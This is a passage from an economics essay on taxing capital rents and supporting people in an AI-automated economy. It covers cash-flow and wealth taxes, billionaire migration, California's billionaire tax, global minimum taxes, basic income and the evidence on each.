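The largest rents in an automated economy may come from market power. Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, while running another copy requires only hardware, and Growiec and colleagues expect this to favour a few very large firms. They also think AI companies are keeping prices low to grow quickly, so modest profits today wouldn't rule out large rents later. The record American profits of 2026 don't prove that there are large rents now, because they include the normal return on everything firms have built.

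One company in a supply chain can also earn rent when the next does not. Suppose a chip costs 30 to make, including a normal return on the factory and the research, and sells for 100. The chipmaker earns 70 of rent, while the data centre that buys the chip pays the full 100 and needs a normal return on it. Taxing the chipmaker's rent doesn't discourage chip production, but taxing the data centre's normal return discourages people from using chips.

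Even a well-aimed tax leaves the chip's price at 100, because the price that maximises the chipmaker's profit before a 60% tax also maximises it afterwards. More competition would raise no revenue but would push the price towards 30, at which the same savings would buy more than three times as many chips. Competition policy may therefore do more good than a tax when the monopoly is in machines, because cheaper machines speed up growth as well as shifting income.

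The rent may also move between firms. If hardware replaces AI software as the scarce input, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a special tax on model developers will lose its base. A cash-flow tax on all firms would tax the rent whichever firms earned it.

### Losses and luck

Suppose owners back ten AI ventures at 100 each. Nine return nothing and one returns 1,100. The owners have turned 1,000 into 1,100, which is the 10% return they needed, so there is no rent. An inspector who looks only at the winner sees a profit of 1,000 on an investment of 100.

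With a 60% cash-flow tax and refunds for the nine failures, the owners together put up 400 and receive 440, so they still earn 10%. Without refunds, each venture puts up the full 100. The winner pays 600 in tax and keeps 500, so the ten owners get back half of what they invested and would not have started. A large company that owned all ten could deduct the nine losses from the one success, so it would lose nothing without refunds. A cash-flow tax without refunds therefore favours established firms over new ones, and would strengthen the market power that helped to justify the tax.

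Returns from real ventures are nearly as lopsided. *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2022) cites a study of American venture capital from 1987 to 2008 in which nearly three-quarters of entrepreneurs got nothing when the investment ended, while a few got more than a billion dollars.

Davidson reports that governments rarely pay such refunds in full. They are understandably reluctant to send public money to failing companies, some of which will have invented their costs. The economist Ross Garnaut and several co-authors proposed letting a firm that couldn't get a refund carry its loss forward with interest and deduct it later. This doesn't help a firm that closes, but it works for one that eventually makes a profit, provided the interest rate is right. In this case the state would need to know the cost of capital to set the rate.

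Davidson also argues that a rent tax is designed as if the state could pay for risky investments with safe borrowing. The tax passes 60% of the risk to taxpayers, and part of the revenue is their reward for bearing it. This matters if the money pays for people's basic support. In the example economy, if output fell by 10% and owners still invested 76 million, the state would collect 54 million and give back 45.6 million. Net revenue would drop by more than 40%, from 14.4 million to 8.4 million. A government that relied on the tax would need reserves for such years.

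### Rewards for invention

Refunds apply to the money people put in, but not to their effort. Suppose an inventor invests 100 of her own money and a year of evenings that she values at 50, and expects the invention to pay 190 a year later. She needs a 10% return on the combined 150, so she must get back at least 165, and she goes ahead. With the 60% cash-flow tax, the refund reduces the money she puts in to 40, but she still gives up evenings worth 50 to her. She now needs to get back 99 and expects only 76 after tax, so she doesn't go ahead.

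Once the invention exists, most of the 190 looks like rent, and taxing it can't undo the work already done. Economists call this kind of return a *quasi-rent*. Taxing it heavily may still discourage the next invention, because other inventors will have seen how this one was taxed.

How much damage this does depends on how much of the gains from inventions the inventor keeps. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001. Margins were only slightly higher when productivity grew faster, which suggests that innovators kept little of what they created. Nordhaus estimated that they captured about 7% of the gains at first and that this share fell by about 20% a year as others caught up, to below 3% after five years. Over an innovation's whole life, they kept about 2.2% of the gains, with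 estimates from 1.3% to 3.3%. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

This should make tax designers cautious about taxing inventors' returns. If an invention is worth 100 to society and its inventor keeps 2.2, a 60% tax on the inventor's share raises about 1.3. If the tax stopped more than about one in 76 such inventions, society would lose more than the treasury collected.

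The same figure can support the opposite view, because Nordhaus counts only profits above the normal return on research, allowing for risk. If inventors had already earned enough to cover their costs, the 2.2% was a bonus, and they might have worked as hard for half of it. We can't tell from an average which inventions depended on the bonus. The data also end in 2001, before a few internet companies grew to dominate their markets, so the share may have risen since. At the time, these profits made up only about 3.8% of all corporate profits, so a tax on them alone would have raised little.

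Jones models what the spread of gains could mean for taxes on the highest incomes. Entrepreneurs in the model turn basic research into products and ways of doing business. A higher top tax rate makes them try less hard, so they produce fewer new ideas. This lowers everybody's income, because everybody uses the ideas.

Suppose the top tax rate rises from 50% to 75% and applies to a tenth of all income. If nobody changed their behaviour, this would raise revenue equal to 2.5% of GDP. In Jones's main case, though, the higher rate lowers output per person by about 7% in the long run. Giving all the revenue to the poorer half of the population would add about 5% to their incomes, less than the 7% they lose.

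In Jones's model, the top income tax rate that raises the most revenue is 91% if innovation is ignored and 65% if it is included. The best rate for ordinary workers is 9%, because having fewer new ideas also lowers their wages. Other reasonable assumptions give results ranging from a 26% subsidy to a 50% tax. Jones says he aims to show that the effect is too large to leave out, not to recommend a rate.

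The result depends on the government having no better way to encourage innovation. Stantcheva (2019), in *Discussion of Chad Jones "Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas"*, stresses the assumption that research subsidies can't reach all innovation. Jones has in mind examples like Walmart's business methods, which did not come from a laboratory that a government could have funded. The evidence on how inventors respond to taxes is mixed. One study that Jones cites found that individual inventors produced 6–9% more patents when they kept 10% more of their income after tax. Another suggests that top tax rates have little effect on whether people become inventors, because the few who get rich can't know in advance that they will, and the tax only takes money they would hardly miss.

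### When AI does the research

Jones's argument depends on the human effort that goes into producing ideas, so it weakens as machines take over that work. The cost of the machines' chips and power remains, and that cost is an investment.

This improves the case for a cash-flow tax. If the inventor in the earlier example buys 50 worth of AI research instead of giving up her evenings, all 150 of her costs are deductible. After the deduction she puts up 60, needs 66 back and receives 76, so the invention goes ahead. The tax discouraged her before because it took a share of her reward, but she could not deduct the value of her effort. If people still choose which problems the machines should work on, that effort remains non-deductible, but there is less of it.

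Owners would still need to recover what they spend on research, and AI could make that harder. Suppose a project costs 100 and at first brings in profits at a rate of 30 a year, which imitation erodes by 20% a year, as in Nordhaus's central estimate. To an owner who needs 10%, those profits are worth

30 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 100,

so the project just pays for itself. If AI helps rivals copy twice as fast, the 0.20 becomes 0.40 and the profits are worth only 60. Nobody would pay for the research unless AI had also cut its cost to 60 or less. Abolishing a cash-flow tax wouldn't help, because the project would lose money without any tax.

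Owners might need longer patents in that case, or the state could pay for the research and let everyone use the results. Public funding should be easier than it is today, because a government can buy machine time by the hour, whereas it can't easily tell how hard human researchers are trying. It could then also subsidise some of the innovation that Jones thinks subsidies miss, though officials would have to tell research from other computing, as they would with a tax on computing power.

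### Promises to share a windfall

A *windfall clause* is an advance promise by an AI company to share its profits widely if they become exceptionally large. Korinek and Lockwood include these clauses among the measures to adopt before machines take over most work, and see them as a kind of insurance. The companies owe little or nothing if AI disappoints, but if it transforms the economy, the money arrives just as wages disappear.

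The promise is also much cheaper to make early. If a company has a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall, promising half of it costs investors $5 billion on average. Once the chance reaches 50%, the same promise costs them $250 billion, so they will fight it.

The clause's definition of a windfall matters a great deal. Suppose one company has invested 10 trillion and earns a normal 10%, or 1 trillion a year. Another has invested 100 billion and earns 500 billion a year. A clause that applied to yearly profits above 600 billion would take money from the first company, which has no rent, and nothing from the second, which has 490 billion of it. A threshold based on the return on all the money invested, including earlier losses, would identify rent much more accurately. The company should also share only the profit above the threshold. If passing the threshold meant sharing half of all its profit,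 the company could keep more by stopping just short of it.

Unlike a cash-flow tax with refunds, a windfall clause gives investors nothing when a venture fails. In the ten-venture example, investors need all of the winner's 1,100 to cover the nine failures, so a promise to share any of it would deter them. If the winner paid 2,000 instead, it could give away the top 900 without deterring them. The threshold therefore has to be eleven times the original stake, and a clause that took effect at double the stake would stop the investment.

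Investors also have to believe that the threshold will stay where it is, and the public has to believe that the company will pay. The company's promise is worth little if its board can vote to cancel it once the company has made a trillion dollars. A serious clause would give an outside body the right to sue and bind any company that later acquired the AI models. It still wouldn't bind rivals that never signed, and they could offer investors the whole windfall. A tax avoids that problem within one country, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest windfall taxes that start above a set return. But Hebous warns in *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?* that a country acting alone would face the same profit shifting and tax competition as with its existing company tax.

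## How owners respond to taxes, and whether their capital leaves

How much a government can take from owners depends on how they react, which economists can learn only from real tax changes. Suppose one of the ten main owners in the AK version of the example economy earns 9 million a year from 45 million of machines, and reports only 8 million after a tax goes up. She may be building fewer machines or saving less, either of which will leave the economy with less capital. Or she may have hidden a million from the tax office while every machine keeps running. She may also have moved some machines, or only herself, to another country, which reduces this government's revenue but leaves the world about as rich as before.

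A tax return shows the same missing million in every case, so the most useful studies are those that can tell these responses apart.

### Why one tax cut raised investment and another did not

In 2003, the United States cut its top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%, and President George W. Bush promised that companies would invest more. Investment rose by 31% over the next five years, but it had risen by 34% in the five years after the recession of the early 1990s without a dividend tax cut.

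Yagan (2015), in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing C-corporations, whose shareholders pay tax on dividends, with S-corporations, whose shareholders instead pay income tax directly on the company's profits. Both work in the same industries and at similar sizes, and their investment had moved together for years before 2003. Yagan used tax returns from 1996 to 2008 for 73,188 private companies with assets between $1 million and $1 billion.

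Investment by the two groups continued to move together after the cut. Yagan estimates the responsiveness of investment to the share of dividends that shareholders keep at 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.08. Shareholders now kept 85 cents of each dollar of dividends instead of about 61, so even the top of that range implies that the cut raised investment by less than 3%. Standard models and earlier estimates implied a rise of roughly 7–14%. The affected companies had noticed the cut, since they immediately raised their payouts to shareholders by 21% relative to S-corporations.

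A likely explanation is that most companies invest profits they already have. Suppose a company has 100 in profit and can earn 10% on it. With a 40% dividend tax, the owner can have 60 now or, if the company invests the money first, 66 next year. With a 15% tax, she can have 85 now or 93.50 next year. Waiting brings her 10% more either way, for the same reason that a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. But the tax matters to a new company that has to raise money from shareholders. An owner who puts in 100 of her own and receives a dividend of 10 keeps 6 with the higher tax and 8.50 with the lower one.

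The study has a serious gap when applied to an AK economy. If the tax cut had led shareholders to save more, and those savings had reached companies of every kind, both groups would have invested more and comparing them would not have shown the increase. Yagan leaves such effects out of the analysis. The result is therefore good evidence about what companies do with their profits, but weak evidence about whether owners invest their wealth in machines or spend it on themselves.

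The 2017 corporate tax cut seems to have had more effect. It lowered the federal tax rate on company profits from 35% to 21% and let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Some firms gained far more than others, depending on what equipment they bought, which deductions they already used and how much business they did abroad. Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy*, found that firms with the average tax change increased domestic investment by 20% relative to firms with no change. When they compared listed American companies with similar foreign ones, the rise was about 15%.

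These figures describe yearly investment, and the stock of machines changes much less. In their model, domestic capital is 7% higher in the long run, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 12.5%. The law's direct cost was 41% of corporate tax revenue, and growth offset only about two of those 41 points over ten years.

Economists dispute even this much. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* concludes that studies of the law, as a whole, don't demonstrate significant effects on the economy. In a 2023 poll, leading American economists were evenly split on whether the law had substantially raised the capital stock, with about a third unsure. The comparisons between firms look sound enough to trust the direction of the effect, but the 7% estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

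Immediate deductions also produced more investment per dollar of lost revenue than the lower rate did. A lower rate rewards owners for machines they bought years ago, while a deduction goes only to people who buy new ones. The result gives some practical support for a cash-flow tax.

The 2017 results probably understate how much investment would respond in an economy without workers. In the model, domestic capital rises by 7%, but it would rise by 13% if wages stayed fixed, because rising wages limit investment. Without that limit, investment would keep rising until something else, such as electricity, became scarce.

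### Saving less or declaring less

Denmark used to have one of the world's highest *wealth taxes*, a yearly tax on what people own. It cut the tax sharply from 1989 and later abolished it. The reform helped some rich households more than others, and Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, used this difference to measure how the tax affected wealth. They found clear effects within a few years, which were larger for the very wealthy than for the moderately wealthy. They then fitted a model of lifetime saving and bequests to these results. In its simulations, they found a "sizeable" long-run response among the very wealthy.

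This is more worrying for a government that taxes owners than Yagan's result, because it concerns households' wealth and not only companies' investment. But part of any such effect would occur even if people didn't change their behaviour. A household that saves 1% of its wealth in tax each year, and spends no more, will be about 16% richer after 15 years. The Danish records also cover taxable wealth, which rises if people report their wealth more honestly. The long-run effect comes from the simulation and has not been observed.

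The Danish result also needs converting before it can be applied to an economy with very high returns, because a given wealth tax takes a smaller share of a higher return. A 1% wealth tax takes a quarter of a 4% return but only a twentieth of a 20% return. The state would need a wealth tax of 10% a year to take half the return on machines in the example economy, and that rate is far outside the range researchers have been able to study.

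Swiss evidence shows that declared wealth can be misleading. Each canton sets its own wealth tax, and in 2022 Marius Brülhart and three co-authors measured how declared wealth changed as the rates diverged. According to *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026), an extra percentage point of tax reduced declared wealth by 43%, and about a quarter of that reduction came from people moving. Falling house prices explained some of the rest. The Swiss team thought lower saving could explain little of what remained. They suspected under-reporting, because Swiss banks don't send their customers' account details to the tax office.

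A wealth tax would be ruinous if all of the 43% were lost capital, but if much of it is money in undeclared accounts, the remedy is to make banks report those accounts. America already requires foreign banks to report US residents' accounts. About 65% of California billionaires' wealth is in large holdings of listed shares, which the owners must disclose and which have a public market price.

Machines should be harder to hide than bank accounts, since they fill buildings and use a lot of power. Valuing the companies that own them may be harder than finding the machines. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so a tax office's choice of valuation date could have more than doubled the bill.

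### How far the rich move

Economists measure migration with a *semi-elasticity*, e, the percentage of taxable wealth that leaves when the wealth tax rises by one percentage point. It is about 10 in Switzerland and similar in Spain. Every Spanish region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax, and the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to the other regions, which Boll and colleagues convert to an e of 8 to 10. Some of these people had moved only on paper, by claiming a second home as their main one.

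Later work on Sweden and Denmark by Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and others also found that wealth taxes lead some of the richest people to emigrate. But so few leave that the effect on the whole economy is small.

If e stays constant, the part of the wealth that remains after a tax of τ is exp(−eτ), and revenue is highest when

τ = 1/e.

With an e of 10, that is a wealth tax of 10% a year. Boll and colleagues calculate that a 1% tax in California would raise 88% of what it would if nobody moved, after allowing for lost income tax. The table applies the same e to the 500 million of machines in the example economy.

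| Yearly wealth tax | Part of a 20% return it takes | Wealth that stays | Revenue if nobody moves | Revenue with migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90% | 5 million | 4.5 million |
| 5% | 25% | 61% | 25 million | 15.2 million |
| 10% | 50% | 37% | 50 million | 18.4 million |
| 15% | 75% | 22% | 75 million | 16.7 million |

The state needs about 50 million to restore the 990 to their old incomes. On these figures, it could never raise 20 million acting alone. A 5% tax would raise most of what a 10% tax would.

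The Swiss and Spanish estimates come from millionaires who could avoid the tax by moving within their own country. Leaving the country is a bigger step, which suggests a lower e. But an owner of 45 million who escapes a 10% tax saves 4.5 million a year, and few people would give up that much to stay where they live. The estimates are reasonable for a small wealth tax in one region, but little more than a guess for a national tax large enough to replace wages.

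Whether owners leave also depends on their age and whether they still work. Boll and colleagues cite a study of American state estate taxes, which take about 8% of a billionaire's fortune at death. Having such a tax reduced by 35% the number of billionaires on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans who died in the state. Younger billionaires responded less, probably because many still had a company to run. If AI ran the companies, a 40-year-old founder would be as free to leave as a retired one.

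A government can charge people for leaving. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and anyone who gives up citizenship owes income tax, currently at 23.8%, on all the gains they haven't yet cashed in. If the owner's entire 45 million is such a gain, leaving costs her 10.7 million. The move takes about 24 years to pay off if she is escaping a 1% wealth tax, but less than two and a half years if she is escaping a 10% tax. An exit tax that works well at today's tax rates would therefore do much less to keep owners in a country that took half of a very high return.

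### California's billionaire tax

California today comes closest to an economy with a few owners and very high returns. According to Boll and colleagues, its 250 billionaires had $2.3 trillion in July 2026, about half of what the state produces in a year, and four of them held 41% of that wealth. Their combined wealth had grown by more than 30% in each of the previous three years, mostly because of AI.

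California's Proposition 40 would have taken 5% of billionaires' fortunes once, spread over five years, mainly to pay for healthcare. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2%, after billionaires had spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The union behind it plans to try again in 2028, but that will be harder because voters also passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot in response (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Proposition 42 bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another public vote can undo it. Voters elsewhere were more willing to tax high incomes. Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a higher rate for people who earn that much (ABC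 News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

Nobody paid the tax, but the threat of it prompted some people to move. It would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, five weeks after the final text came out. Fortune (2026) counted six of the state's then 214 billionaires who had reportedly left before that date, and they would have owed $27 billion. The Google founder Larry Page spent $173 million on homes in Miami and stood to avoid nearly $15 billion, according to Lake (2026), in *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*. Others stayed. Burleigh (2026), in *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*, reports that Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defence company Anduril and is worth $5.9 billion, opposed the tax but said he wasn't leaving.

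Buying a house in Florida doesn't end a person's tax residence in California. Boll and colleagues point out that Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, still worked in Silicon Valley and that Mark Zuckerberg still ran Meta there. Of the four richest, they think only Page could plausibly claim to have left before the deadline. If he and three less wealthy billionaires had succeeded, estimated revenue would have dropped from $104 billion to $89 billion, mostly because of Page. An average response is again a poor guide to revenue when there are so few owners, because one person in 250 could have cost the state more than a tenth of the money.

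Boll and colleagues are not neutral. Emmanuel Saez was an unpaid adviser to the campaign on the tax's design and revenue estimate. Critics expected the tax to raise only about $30 billion, and to lose money overall once departing billionaires stopped paying income tax.

- **How much income tax the founders pay.** An opponent writing in City Journal put the loss from departures at nearly $4.5 billion a year. Boll and colleagues put it at between $0.15 billion and $0.56 billion, because founders rarely sell shares. Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023. Company filings support the lower figures, though they don't show what founders earn from other investments.
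- **Whether people would stay away.** *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* argues that a state which has taxed wealth once can't credibly promise not to do it again, so owners will react to every future tax they expect. Boll and colleagues reply that if no second tax came, the fear would fade, and that some people would return while new fortunes replaced the rest.

The critics are right that expectations matter, since people who left after 1 January could no longer escape the one-off tax and must have been worried about later ones. But the critics' estimate treats the departures as permanent even if no later taxes follow, which seems too pessimistic.

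Investors showed no sign of avoiding California while the vote was pending. Californian start-ups received 48% of equity investment in American start-ups between 2006 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 82% in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that such taxes are harmless, because a few huge AI companies account for most of the rise and might have attracted even more without the proposal. But it does suggest that a one-off 5% tax matters little to investors who hope to double their money.

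### Whether the machines would leave too

When Page moved to Miami, Google's data centres stayed where they were. *Google's founders are snapping up Miami mansions* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the company started acquiring office space there, but a tax on machines where they are located would still have reached nearly all of Google's. Such a tax fails only if owners move their machines or install new ones elsewhere.

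Automation could make a country's share of the world's machines fall much faster when new investment stops, even if no existing machine moves abroad. Suppose machines lose 5% of their value each year and the world's stock of them grows by 3% a year. After five years without new investment, a country still has about 67% of its former share. Now suppose machines lose 20% a year, as chips might when each new model is much better, and the world's stock grows by 15.2% a year, as in the untaxed example economy. After five years without new investment, the country has only 16% of its former share.

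A factory today also needs people who know how to run it, and they have homes and families. A firm that leaves a city has to persuade them to come or train replacements. Robots can be moved even to a desert, and the software that controls them can be in use on another continent within hours.

Machines would still be hard to move because they need electricity, cooling and land, and few places have plenty of all three. If a data centre saves 30 a year by using hydroelectric power in one valley, the local government can tax it up to 30 a year more than rival governments do before the owner gains by leaving. Only a few firms make advanced chips, and the governments of the countries where they operate can stop sales to a tax haven. Owners also need courts and police they can trust. Once the machines on an island with no taxes earn a hundred times what its people do, its government will be tempted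 to seize the machines, which makes the island less attractive to owners.

The American experience after 2017 suggests that companies build factories where they are useful. The 2017 law set a minimum tax of 10.5% on certain foreign profits but exempted profits equal to 10% of the value of a company's buildings and equipment abroad, which rewarded companies for building there. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that this raised American multinationals' foreign capital by an extra 10–18% within two years, mostly outside tax havens. The same companies also invested more at home, apparently because their foreign and domestic plants made each other more productive.

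That last finding may not hold under full automation. A company today might design a product in California and assemble it in Mexico because each place has different workers. If identical robots could do both jobs anywhere, a factory abroad would be more likely to replace one at home.

### What a global minimum tax can do

Countries can limit tax competition by agreeing on a minimum tax rate. Under rules negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. Suppose such a company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can collect another €10 million, and if it doesn't, the company's home country can. The company pays €15 million either way, so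 the low rate no longer attracts such companies.

The European Union, Britain and Japan are among those that have adopted the rules. The United States has not, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the parts that let one country tax profits earned in another. They cited America's own minimum tax on foreign profits, which Congress had just raised to about 12.6%. Other countries can still charge American companies the 15% on profits earned within their own borders, but if a tax haven chooses not to, only the American tax applies. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so this lower minimum applies to their profits in such havens.

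Even a floor without exceptions would be too low for a post-labour economy. The OECD rules exempt a return on buildings and equipment, and this exempt return will settle at 5% of their value. In the example economy, that exempts 25 million of the machines' 100 million income, and 15% of the remaining 75 million is about 11 million. If competition pushed every country down to the floor, each of the 1,000 people would get about 11,000 a year, but the 990 each need about 50,000 more than they have. The floor would have to be several times higher, and a country with cheap power and few people would then gain a lot by refusing to join.

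A country can also protect part of its revenue without other countries' agreement by taxing companies according to where they sell. California does this. If a carmaker sells 20% of its American cars there, it pays the state's corporate tax on 20% of its American profits, wherever its owner lives and the cars are built. Customers are much less likely than factories to move for tax reasons. But in the example economy without taxes, people buy only 24% of output, and the rest is new machines. A tax on sales of those machines would fall on whoever installs them in the country, which would give owners a reason to install them elsewhere.

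## Paying people who no longer live on wages

However much a government collects from owners, it still has to decide who gets the money and on what conditions. Most benefits today have rules meant to keep people in work or to limit help to the few who need it. Automation would weaken the case for both kinds of rule.

### Why benefits come with conditions

Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 can't find work, and the state wants each of them to have 20,000 a year. Paying only those 50 costs 1 million, while paying everyone costs 20 million. But if the payment stopped as soon as somebody found a job, a woman who took part-time work at 15,000 would be 5,000 worse off, so governments usually withdraw support gradually. If they take back 50 cents for each dollar she earns, she ends up with 27,500. This affects her like a 50% tax on her pay, and anyone earning less than 40,000 now qualifies for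 some support.

Officials use work tests because they can't easily tell people who can't work from people who would rather not, just as tax offices can't see what people could have earned. The tests require claimants to apply for jobs, attend training or report every week. This makes the benefit less attractive to anyone who could be earning money in those hours, but it also wears down people who are ill.

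After automation, a means test that excluded the ten main owners in the example economy would cut the cost of support by only 1%, because the other 990 of the 1,000 people would need it. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, add that officials find it far harder to establish people's capital income than their wages. Reducing benefits as income rises would also start to discourage saving. Each of the 990 gets about 9,600 a year from machines, and a benefit that shrank by 50 cents for each dollar of that income would act as a 50% capital income tax on the smallest owners.

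Work tests for benefits would lose their purpose too, since wages come to only 5% of output. Extra help for disabled people would still make sense, because they need to pay for a wheelchair or a carer whether or not they have a job.

Korinek and Juelfs would keep benefits targeted for now but stop making them depend on work. They accept that targeted benefits still reach the needy more efficiently than an equal payment to everyone would.

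### Four ways to pay people

A *basic income* gives everyone the same cash payment, with no work or means test. A person who takes a job keeps the whole payment, so it doesn't reduce the reward for working. It can still lead people to work less because they need wages less.

A wage subsidy tops up what people earn. The American version, the Earned Income Tax Credit, goes mainly to low-paid parents. It works well when wages are low but still worth having. After automation, each person in the example economy earns 5,000, so a subsidy would have to add 8 dollars to every dollar of wages to give them another 40,000. People would have a reason to give up time worth almost 45,000 to them to produce 5,000 of output. People without jobs would get nothing. Growiec and colleagues find that revenue from a capital tax reduces inequality less if the state spends it on wage subsidies than if the state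 divides it equally among everyone.

The state could instead guarantee everyone a job. Suppose 990 people take public jobs in which each produces 5,000 of output and gives up free time worth 15,000. The net loss is 10,000 per person, which adds up to about 10% of the economy's output but would not appear in any budget. The state would also have to pay for supervisors and offices. Korinek and Juelfs describe a private version, in which firms must hire a certain number of people per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Firms would have a reason to make these jobs pleasant, because people accept less pay for work they enjoy.

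| Support | Who gets it | Effect on the choice to work | Main weakness after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Everyone | People need wages less, but keep all they earn | High tax rates |
| Means-tested support | People with low incomes | People also lose support as they earn | Excludes almost nobody and discourages saving |
| Wage subsidy | People with jobs | Rewards work, however little it produces | Misses people without jobs |
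| Guaranteed job | People who accept public work | Ties income to working hours | Uses up time that people value more than the output |

### When support should depend on work

Korinek and Juelfs ask how a state that cared equally about everyone would share out work and income. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A person should work only if her output is worth more to society than her free time is to her.
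2. As society gets richer, a little more output matters less, while an hour of free time is worth as much as ever. The least productive people should therefore stop working first. Many current systems do the opposite and push people with low earning power into jobs.
3. Some people like their work for the company, the routine or the sense of purpose. If they like it enough, they should carry on even if they produce nothing that anyone would buy. They need no subsidy for this, because they already take their own enjoyment into account.
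4. The state should therefore reward work only for benefits that the worker leaves out of her decision. Some of these go to other people, as when jobs create friendships or keep politics stable (*externalities*). Others go to the worker herself, but she underestimates them, as when a lonely person doesn't realise how much a regular schedule would help (*internalities*).

Measured in money, the right subsidy is

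subsidy = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit she expects).

Suppose a librarian produces 5,000 of output a year, and her free time is worth 11,000 to her. Her colleagues' company is worth 4,000 to her, but she thinks it is worth only 1,000. Other people gain 3,000 from having her there. She expects 6,000 from the job, so she quits, although its full value is 12,000. A subsidy of 6,000 would keep her there, with 3,000 for the value she overlooks and 3,000 for the benefit to others. If her job harmed other people, for instance because her commute added to traffic jams, the formula could give a tax on her work instead.

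The result comes from an idealised economy in which the state can redistribute income at no cost. A real government might also want people to work because it needs to tax their wages. This need for revenue is a serious objection while wages are a third of income, but a small one when they are 5%.

The formula is harder to apply because people disagree about what work is good for. Korinek and Juelfs worry that a work requirement would let some people impose their view on others. They also ask whether something other than a job could provide the same benefits more cheaply. Joining a choir, for example, may prevent loneliness as well as working in an office does.

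### Whether people need jobs

People who lose their jobs often suffer worse physical and mental health, withdraw from friends, and see their families break down and their children do less well at school, according to a 2015 research survey by Jennie Brand that Korinek and Juelfs cite. But they also cite work by Raquel Fonseca and others which finds that retirement makes people happier on average. Retired people don't have jobs either, but they have an income and are widely seen as having earned their rest.

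Korinek and Juelfs conclude that much of the harm of not working comes from the social setting. They want governments to present the end of work as a well-deserved retirement for humanity, and societies to build new customs that give people purpose and company. They admit that it might take a new generation to accept this, and until then they would support jobs for those who want them.

The comparison with retirement is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Retired people can look back on decades of work, and many chose when to stop. A 20-year-old who will never have a job may not feel that she has earned anything.

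The evidence on job loss also supports work requirements less than it seems to. The case for requiring work depends on people underestimating the value of a job, but people who lose a job they wanted usually know what they have lost. Their unhappiness shows only that jobs can be valuable. The harm to their children is better evidence, because it falls on someone other than the person who would be required to work, though the loss of the parent's income may explain part of it.

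Many jobs may offer little beyond the pay. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2022 Gallup survey that found nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged at work, and suggest that a benefit smaller than their wage would compensate these people for losing their jobs. That goes further than the survey supports, since a worker who is not engaged may still rely on her colleagues for company. Together, these points support offering jobs to people who want them more than they support requiring everyone to have one.

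### Whether a basic income misreads capitalism

In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, the philosopher Nieswandt (2020) objects to the idea that automation will make a basic income necessary. Her example is a shoe factory where 100 workers make 2,000 pairs a day. A robot then doubles each worker's output. The owner could halve everyone's hours, dismiss half the workers, or keep everyone on full time and sell 4,000 pairs. Selling more shoes is the most profitable choice as long as there are buyers. Even a factory owned by its workers couldn't choose the shorter day, because rivals that kept longer hours would undercut it. Nieswandt therefore expects automation to bring more products rather than mass unemployment or more leisure. She notes that American workers had become about five times as productive since 1947, yet most still worked forty hours a week or more.

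This explains the past well, but it depends on the robot needing a person to finish each shoe. If another robot can finish them more cheaply, an owner who wants 4,000 pairs will buy more robots. Nieswandt thought this unlikely because researchers then expected AI to remain limited to narrow, repetitive tasks. AI has since gone well beyond such tasks.

Her other objection still holds. Supporters of a basic income after automation usually justify it by need. In their view, the machines' income still belongs to the owners, and everyone else gets help because they can't earn a living. There is no means test only because nearly everybody would pass it. Nieswandt points out that people tend to admire those who live on dividends and look down on those who live on benefits, although both live off other people's work. A basic income justified by need doesn't change this attitude. LPE Project's *Beyond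 Redistribution* similarly complains that technology leaders who champion a basic income present job losses as inevitable and leave ownership as concentrated as before.

A basic income could instead be justified as something society owes people. In 1797, the political writer Thomas Paine proposed a payment to every young adult as compensation for the unequal ownership of land. This justification might help protect a basic income from cuts, because people defend what they are owed more fiercely than they would defend a gift, but it would still leave the machines with their present owners.

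Nieswandt also rebuts a common argument that owners should fund a basic income so that they have customers. If the owners of a shoe company provide the money people use to buy its shoes, they might as well give the shoes away.

### How people respond to unearned money

The *income effect* is economists' term for the tendency to work less when money arrives from elsewhere. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report on one of the best American trials, run by the non-profit research group OpenResearch. In the trial, 1,000 people with low incomes, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, which raised their household income by about 40% on average. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. All participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined.

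By the paper's revised estimates of January 2026, recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group. The share of recipients in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by 28 cents. Most of the freed time went on leisure. Recipients who were out of work took a little longer to find jobs but did not find better ones.

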